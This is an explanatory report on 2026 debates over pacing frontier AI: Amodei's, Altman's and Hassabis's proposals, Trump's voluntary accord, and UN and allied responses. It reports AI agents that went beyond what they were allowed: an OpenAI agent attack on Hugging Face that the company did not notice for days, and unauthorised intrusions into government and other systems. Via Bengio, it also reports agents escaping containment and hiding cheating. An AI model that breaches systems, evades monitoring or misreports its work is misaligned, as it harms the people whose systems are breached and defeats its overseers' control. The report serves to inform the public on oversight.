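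Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI realized only days later that its own models were responsible. That delay matters more to the argument about pacing than the damage does, because a company cannot correct an AI system if it does not know what the system is doing.

Amodei wrote that the agents in the attack worked as a group and that some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should behave as if this one had happened to it. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the episode may have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm this at the time, but said it had shut down the research model, encrypted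 it and cut off its researchers' access.

It is unclear whether the law that Anthropic had proposed in June would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The proposal defines a "critical safety incident" to include the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The attack seems to fit none of these. OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

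The second shock came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. The post had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quoted it. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about how seriously insiders take the risk of extinction, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, that is, to make it pursue what people intend.

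Amodei published his essay four days later. Forlini describes the September appeals as a response to the alarm that followed Coxon's post. Amodei gave two other reasons, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, so the resignation may have affected the timing of his essay more than its requests.

### Amodei's three steps

In January 2026, Amodei still thought it essentially impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026) points out his change of position in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, an annotated French translation of the September essay.

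Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

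Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is for every frontier lab to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to make other frontier companies do the same. Puel says this is the first time a lab has committed to such a measure without waiting for its rivals, but calls the measure modest. Evaluators make it possible to check later promises to slow down, but do not slow anything down themselves.

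Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

As a third step, Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to seek terms with China and other authoritarian states as far as they can, without underestimating how hard it is to verify compliance. According to Forlini, Amodei wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. At a bare minimum, he wants them to agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Both countries already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons however a country designs them, so the minimum deal would add little to the law. It might still be a comparatively easy place to start.

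Amodei combined this offer with a demand that the US government "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also asked for action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad.

Amodei reasons that the two requests support each other, because chip controls that lengthen the democracies' lead over China also give them more room to slow down on their own. The bargain looks worse for China, which would have to limit the pace of its AI development and still go without the chips. In return it would get a slower American program and a lower risk that an American lab loses control of its AI. How much China values that would depend on how seriously its government takes loss of control.

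### Altman's one-page deal

Altman spoke to *Fortune* on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared. He said the deal, which he thought would win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize, "should be easy to agree to" and could fit on one page.

According to Ma, Altman wants an agreement that sets rules for developing and testing AI and for monitoring its alignment, which each side would have to meet before going further. The two countries, or an international body, would oversee the rules, watch for cheating, and try to prevent either country from pulling far ahead in AI. When *Fortune* asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enough, Altman said it probably would not. But he would welcome a smaller agreement, and said that even shared standards and testing would be "a wonderful accomplishment".

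Altman's outline is more even-handed than Amodei's plan because the same rules would bind both countries, and neither would fall behind by obeying them. It is also much less detailed. A single page could state these principles, and Altman may be right that this part is easy, but they would not slow anyone down unless negotiators also agreed on which tests to use and who could enter whose laboratories. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two governments had not yet reached a basic understanding on which models to test, or how, and that any kind of agreement was "a long way" off.

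Over the next few days, Altman asked the US government in a post on X to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. His most expensive decision was to put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

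### Two proposals on 30 November

By late November Trump and Xi had met and announced an incident hotline, which Amodei praised. On 30 November he published a more detailed plan, and so did Altman and Greg Brockman.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law on frontier AI. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also pace development in general and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under that limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. In September, the phrase "speed limit" had referred to a deal with China.

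Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. If AI became good enough at research to build its successor almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow a lab about 26 generations of models a year (365 ÷ 14), a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. At present a new model takes much longer to build, so Anthropic's rule probably slows it little. The wait would matter most in the runaway case that Amodei fears.

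Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no law or treaty required this slowdown. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and developers could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The two men suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

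A 90-day waiting period lets a lab proceed afterward whether or not anybody has learned how to make its model safe. Under Altman and Brockman's capability limit, the wait would depend on the lab's safeguards, so a lab with good ones might not have to wait at all and a lab without them might have to wait forever. The promises that 16 companies made at Seoul in 2024 also tied development to safeguards, but each company chose its own threshold. Under Altman and Brockman's plan the companies would share one, so they would have to agree on how to measure capability and on who decides whether a safeguard is adequate.

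### Where the three men differ

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want the US government to help set and enforce common rules for the frontier labs. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay, added that "the details need working through" and presented his standards body as part of the answer.

| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When to slow down** | Now, without stopping | Now, if others do too; further progress depends on safeguards | When the standards body finds it necessary |
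| **China** | Seek a deal, but keep denying it chips | One set of rules for both countries | Begin with a US-led body |
| **Who enforces** | The US government, with outside evaluators inside the labs | Both governments or an international body | An industry-funded body under US oversight |

The lab leaders moved closer together on timing during the year. In July OpenAI still described pacing as a future step, but in September Altman asked for it. Hassabis has called for "urgent action" in the "precious window" before artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. But in July he proposed building an institution that could slow the industry later, which is closer to the employees' statement than to Amodei's September essay.

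The leaders differ more over China. In Altman's view, both countries fear a dangerous imbalance of power, and a pact should prevent one. Amodei wants the democracies to keep their lead during the slowdown and, if possible, afterward. At the Group of Seven summit in June, Hassabis had joined Amodei in asking for a US-led coalition. In earlier years he had suggested an IAEA-style inspectorate, so he may see the American body as a first step.

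The three companies have cooperated most on enforcement. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, with FINRA again as the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Critics, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubt that the industry should police itself at all. Even a strict American body would have no authority over a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou. Chinese labs would slow down only if they chose to or their government made them.

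## How did Trump and his government respond to lab leaders?

Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies, which promised to check their own systems and hire outsiders to check them too. The accord does not limit how fast the companies may build new systems. That morning Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

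The administration had already moved a little toward the labs in June. After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump waited more than 16 months before issuing a full one of his own. The order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to some advanced models before release, but the White House had not claimed the power to stop a release. Mondaq (2026) calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might impede innovation. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), sees it as a continuation of Biden's voluntary approach, now centered on cybersecurity and national security. King & Spalding, another law firm, notes that the government will measure models' hacking abilities partly with classified tests. Officials reportedly argued over the order before Trump signed it,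 and a May draft had included a 90-day voluntary review.

### Trump's answers in September

On Monday, 14 September, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. According to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), it was the third time in three days that he had argued against new safety rules. In another post, he said people were worried only because the United States was so far ahead, and warned them not to "kill the Golden Goose".

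Vance was milder. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly, but he distrusted companies that came "begging the government to regulate them". He said this felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*).

Later that day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles discussing Amodei's proposal, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and said the push to slow down might come from political opponents or from China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Huang agreed with him. In a less quoted part of the call, reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng, citing TechCrunch, Trump said the country should be careful and take suitable safety measures, as long as this did not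 mean stopping an industry. The accord he signed two weeks later is more consistent with this remark than with his dismissal of the dangers.

On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He said China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But American and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), so his posts don't fully reflect what his government was doing.

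The Justice Department offers weak protection against loss of control. Prosecutors act after a crime, and the main federal law against hacking generally covers only knowing or intentional break-ins. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors also need to know that an incident happened. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year without the company noticing at the time.

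Trump's argument about China is more serious, since a country that slows down alone may well lose its lead. But it isn't an argument against Altman's proposal, which would bind both countries, or Amodei's, which didn't go so far as to let China pull ahead.

### The industry's conflicting advice

Trump could find a prominent technology executive to support almost any position on the pace of AI development. Altman, siding with Amodei and Musk, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

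Huang thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, but he called Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, courageous. Zuckerberg still wanted to leave safety to each company. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI "czar" but still advised him on AI, argued that Altman and Amodei could control their own pace without any new regulatory framework.

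Both camps said publicly that they wanted safe models, but they disagreed about whether the work needs extra time. If the summer's hacks were ordinary engineering failures, better monitoring could fix them while development continued at full speed, and Huang would be right. If models are gaining abilities faster than anyone can learn to control them, more monitoring will mostly produce earlier warnings, and somebody will still have to decide to wait. OpenAI's slowness to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models is consistent with both explanations, because it was a monitoring failure but happened at one of the best-funded labs in the world.

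Huang seems to have had the best access. Experts cited in The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) believe he has disproportionate influence on Trump compared with other technology executives. At the White House lunch on 29 September, he sat at Trump's right. He also questioned Amodei there about his warnings and led the push to rename AI "super intelligence", according to Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026). It is less clear that Huang changed Trump's mind. Trump had opposed most AI regulation since his first day back in office, and may have called Huang because they already agreed.

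Trump also had his own reasons to prefer Huang's view. Spending on AI accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term, and Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. With the midterm elections six weeks away, an agreement that promised safety without slowing anyone down suited Trump.

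### The White House Accord

Trump's guests on 29 September included Huang, Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Nadella, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was giving the keynote at an OpenAI event that day. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Vance, Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson also came. Afterward Trump led the executives out to the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. He called the accord "almost like a constitution" (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

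Huang, Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Brockman signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" for their companies, and Trump signed as president. Nadella and Bezos did not sign, although Microsoft and Amazon had joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Under the commitment, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit.

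| Layer | What the companies promised | What the text leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking | Which results are too dangerous |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How independent the team is |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Whom to hire and how much to show them |
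| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Whether to delay a model in the meantime |

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The promise about hacking responds to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but committed to them whether or not that happens.

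The accord's outside auditor differs from the evaluator Amodei had asked for. Amodei's model was the bank supervisor, who works for the government. The accord's auditor is more like an accountant hired by the bank, and need only assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what the controls are intended to do, an auditor could truthfully approve a lax system that works as designed.

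Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties, so a company that ignores it risks mainly embarrassment. It is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024 in one respect, because those required each company to set a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to train or release, and the accord sets none. Its governance terms are stronger, since a company's own directors and an outsider must now look at the controls. The accord does not address the pace of development, bind any Chinese lab or provide for talks with China.

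In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish anyone. He goes too far when he describes the audits as handed over to the companies' own boards, since the third layer requires an outsider. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the promises will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

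The libertarian think tank the Cato Institute was friendlier. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, while leaving other questions about governing frontier AI open. The people involved disagreed about what they had done. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility" for safety.

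### Deadlines in December

Trump said at the September meeting that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. By mid-October, a White House AI task force had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

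On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal safety team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December. According to the Chinese financial site CFi, the companies should also publish a roadmap by then for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

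The deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor on time. A company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty, though. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so for their first weeks they may have only each company's own rules to audit against. The standards could fix the accord's largest weakness if they specify which test results require a company to hold back a model. They will add little to the September text if they only require every company to have a monitoring system.

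### What speaking out can cost

Anthropic has had the worst relations with Trump's government of any frontier lab. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work, and the administration held up the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Pentagon dispute began over something other than Amodei's warnings about AI, so this treatment shouldn't all be read as punishment for them.

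Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. That disagreement is about what a customer may do with a product, and a company could take Anthropic's side while opposing any slowdown. Neither the designations nor the lawsuits can be a response to the September essay, because a court had already ruled on one of the designations in August. Altman and Musk also asked for or endorsed pacing, but the Pentagon did not designate their companies.

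The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

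The majority's reasoning could affect other labs. A developer that can correct a model's behavior after delivery can usually restrict its behavior too. If the government treats that ability as a threat, labs that want military contracts have a reason to give up some of the control that safety work depends on.

The contract dispute and the advocacy began separately, but Trump has linked them. In his post of 14 September he attacked Amodei by name and boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things, a remark the Associated Press took to be about Anthropic. Other executives could reasonably conclude that a public quarrel with this government is damaging, whatever started it. The damage has limits, though, since Amodei had lunch at the White House and signed the accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company.

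### The cryptography warning

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

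Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks foreign codes, had urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real and involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The private warning probably gave the government time to start protecting itself before attackers knew there was anything to look for.

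The NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

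Less than three months after Trump called the case for slowing down a hoax, his government asked two labs to slow down in one field. The request was much narrower than pacing, since it did not cover training new models. But it rested on the same idea, that a discovery can arrive before anyone has prepared for it. It also met the same objection. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favored careful disclosure but argued against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

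### Which requests did Trump grant?

The table covers the lab leaders' main requests on safety and pacing, as they stood on 6 December 2026.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Common safety standards | Partly met: minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January |
| Outside evaluators inside every frontier lab | Diluted: six companies will hire auditors, with no guaranteed level of access |
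| Hassabis's standards body, able to slow the industry | Diluted: companies meet to write standards, but nobody can order a slowdown |
| Mandatory tests, with government power to block a release | Refused for now: access and audits remain voluntary |
| Government backing for limits on pace | Refused |
| A deal with China on pace | Refused in public, though Trump and Xi agreed to talks and an incident hotline |

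Trump mostly endorsed steps the companies could have taken without him, such as hiring auditors and forming board committees. Anthropic had already promised, more than two weeks before the lunch, to admit outside evaluators. Trump did not provide what only a government can, such as a legal duty on every lab or an agreement with Beijing. Congress could still create the legal duty, and its supporters could cite the accord's mention of future laws.

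Trump's involvement got Zuckerberg and Huang to sign the same safety promises as Amodei, which Amodei's essay could not do. Both men had opposed a collective slowdown, and they now have to meet the same deadlines as he does. Getting their signatures may have required leaving out any limit on speed. An accord with such a limit would probably have lost the support of Meta and Nvidia, and perhaps of Trump as well.

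## What response did lab leaders get at the UN and from other governments?

Lab leaders found governments outside Washington far more willing to regulate AI, though most of those governments have no frontier lab to regulate. Between February and November 2026, the leaders made their case at a summit in New Delhi, the Group of Seven meeting in Évian, the UN Security Council and a gathering in Paris. Dozens of countries supported common rules of some kind. The United States opposed any new global controls, and China wanted the UN to lead but did not offer to slow its AI development.

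### New Delhi and Évian

Prime Minister Modi hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in New Delhi in February. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Pichai attended, as did Macron and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI, as he had suggested in 2023. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The labs were not very united either. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, did not hold hands when Modi had the executives join and raise hands for a photograph.

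The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organizations. It was the first text in the summit series that both had endorsed since Bletchley. They could probably both accept it because it required nothing of them. It called only for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and favored voluntary, industry-led measures. In separate commitments, AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Those commitments are useful to a country like India but have little to do with loss of control.

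The Group of Seven lunch in Évian in June was smaller. Trump attended, so Amodei and Hassabis could make their request for a US-led coalition in front of him. China does not belong to the Group of Seven, so even agreement from everyone there would not have slowed a Chinese lab.

### The Security Council meeting

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to convene ministers on 23 September, the day before Trump's summit with Xi. Britain had called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France's meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains. France argued that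 the subject belonged before the Council because AI spreads knowledge that people can use for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons.

Four outsiders briefed the ministers: Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Two Chinese companies had also received invitations. The day before the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek would speak. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, expected Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, to speak as well. Neither seems to have spoken, so the Council apparently heard from no one who would have to slow down a Chinese lab. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow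 more powerful* (2026) mentions executives from three companies, all American. The fullest account of the speeches, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), also mentions only the four briefers, and China's state news agency would hardly have left out a Chinese one. It is not clear why the Chinese companies were missing.

According to Roytburg, Amodei said, "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." He proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's promises, and finally adopt common testing standards and a global alert system for serious AI incidents.

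The order of Amodei's list makes sense if trust has to grow, because governments can ban biological weapons without revealing anything about their laboratories, while verification would require them to reveal a great deal. But an alert system does not have to wait for verification, since one government can warn another about a runaway agent without letting inspectors in. Treasury Secretary Bessent had already said that week that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism to China, so the two countries were starting near the end of the list.

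Altman also wanted fast, accurate and shared reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings. The Center on International Cooperation notes that Australia's prime minister disclosed such an incident on the day Altman spoke, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. But a company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI had taken days to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

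Altman went further, saying, according to Xinhua, that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He did not say who should judge the evidence. Reuters quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

Bengio thought governments should make those decisions by licensing frontier AI. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the companies themselves say their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solution. He said that over the summer their agents had escaped containment, carried out coordinated cyberattacks and changed answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the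 behavior.

He also rejected the idea that the labs are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Altman lent this some support when he told the same meeting that OpenAI had slowed its development before. A license requirement would protect a cautious company from reckless domestic competitors, since all of them would need permission to proceed, but not from foreign rivals unless their governments required licenses too. Bengio also asked for international agreements, a common definition of an AI incident, and a shared way to report incidents.

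Delangue was more worried about who controls AI. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers may have better AI than defenders, and a few companies or countries may have better AI than everyone else. He wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, which record everything an agent did. He also warned against letting science-fiction imagery shape policy.

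His evidence came from the July attack, when safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them to defend its systems, so the team used an open-weight model from China instead. Restricting AI can hinder defenders in this way, and the other briefers' plans do not obviously address the problem. But this is one case, from a company whose business is hosting open models, and attackers can download the same open models as defenders. Giving vetted security teams access to closed models might fix the problem without making every model open.

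### How governments answered

Britain gave the most enthusiastic response. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the company chiefs were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster. He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the Group of Twenty (G20) and to seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that countries "must now regulate AI".

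Kratsios refused on behalf of the United States, saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify creating international structures to restrain it. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* adds that Kratsios wanted each country to develop its own rules and its own ability to understand and use AI.

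Kratsios warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which is different from opposing dialogue. His position is compatible with a direct line to Beijing, but not with a UN inspectorate or the international body that Altman had suggested as one way to police a deal.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, disagreed with Kratsios and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He also called for a broadly accepted framework soon, better emergency response and cooperation across borders, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Fu's main complaint was about exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides. He asked for open-source AI and more say for developing countries, and promoted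 the AI cooperation organization that China had launched in July. Xinhua's account of the speech does not mention the pace of development, so Fu's disagreement with Kratsios does not mean China supports the lab leaders' plan.

The foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of China's organization, agreed that people must keep control of AI but warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". This may be the objection that matters most in the developing world. Roytburg reads it as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favor a few leading models over open ones.

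Amodei is especially open to this criticism because he wants to deny China advanced chips and has said openly that doing so would help keep democracies ahead. Altman's demand that the same rules bind everyone is easier to defend. Testing AI models for biological weapons risks or for agents that could escape control need not deny anyone technology, as long as countries can keep using and improving models that pass.

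### Two declarations without Washington and Beijing

Some leaders had already begun to act without the United States and China. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. It cited AI systems that had bypassed safeguards during testing. Støre had texted Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada to ask for support, and Carney replied within 10 minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports this exchange and also reports that Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

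The call started with 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later it had the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and were open to an international oversight body, which is close to what Amodei had asked of Washington in June. Trump's accord, a week after the call, made neither testing nor oversight compulsory.

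Macron's Paris Call followed on 9 November, and this time companies signed alongside governments. They affirm a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes pledges to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

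Only six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. In seven weeks, mandatory testing had become testing at the signatories' discretion, perhaps because the companies would not have signed otherwise.

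The promise to share warnings is more useful, because Altman, Amodei and Bengio had all asked the Council for something like it. But it has large gaps as long as Google and Meta stay out, and nobody can say a signatory's warning is late if the text sets no deadline.

### Guterres's year and Britain's G20

On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Speakers had already raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements to the General Assembly in September, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

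But Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline, and no secretary-general can make a state negotiate. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections, but its resolutions do not bind its members. The Security Council can bind every country, and in 2004 it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle add a rule about AI and biological weapons, but the United States or China could veto it.

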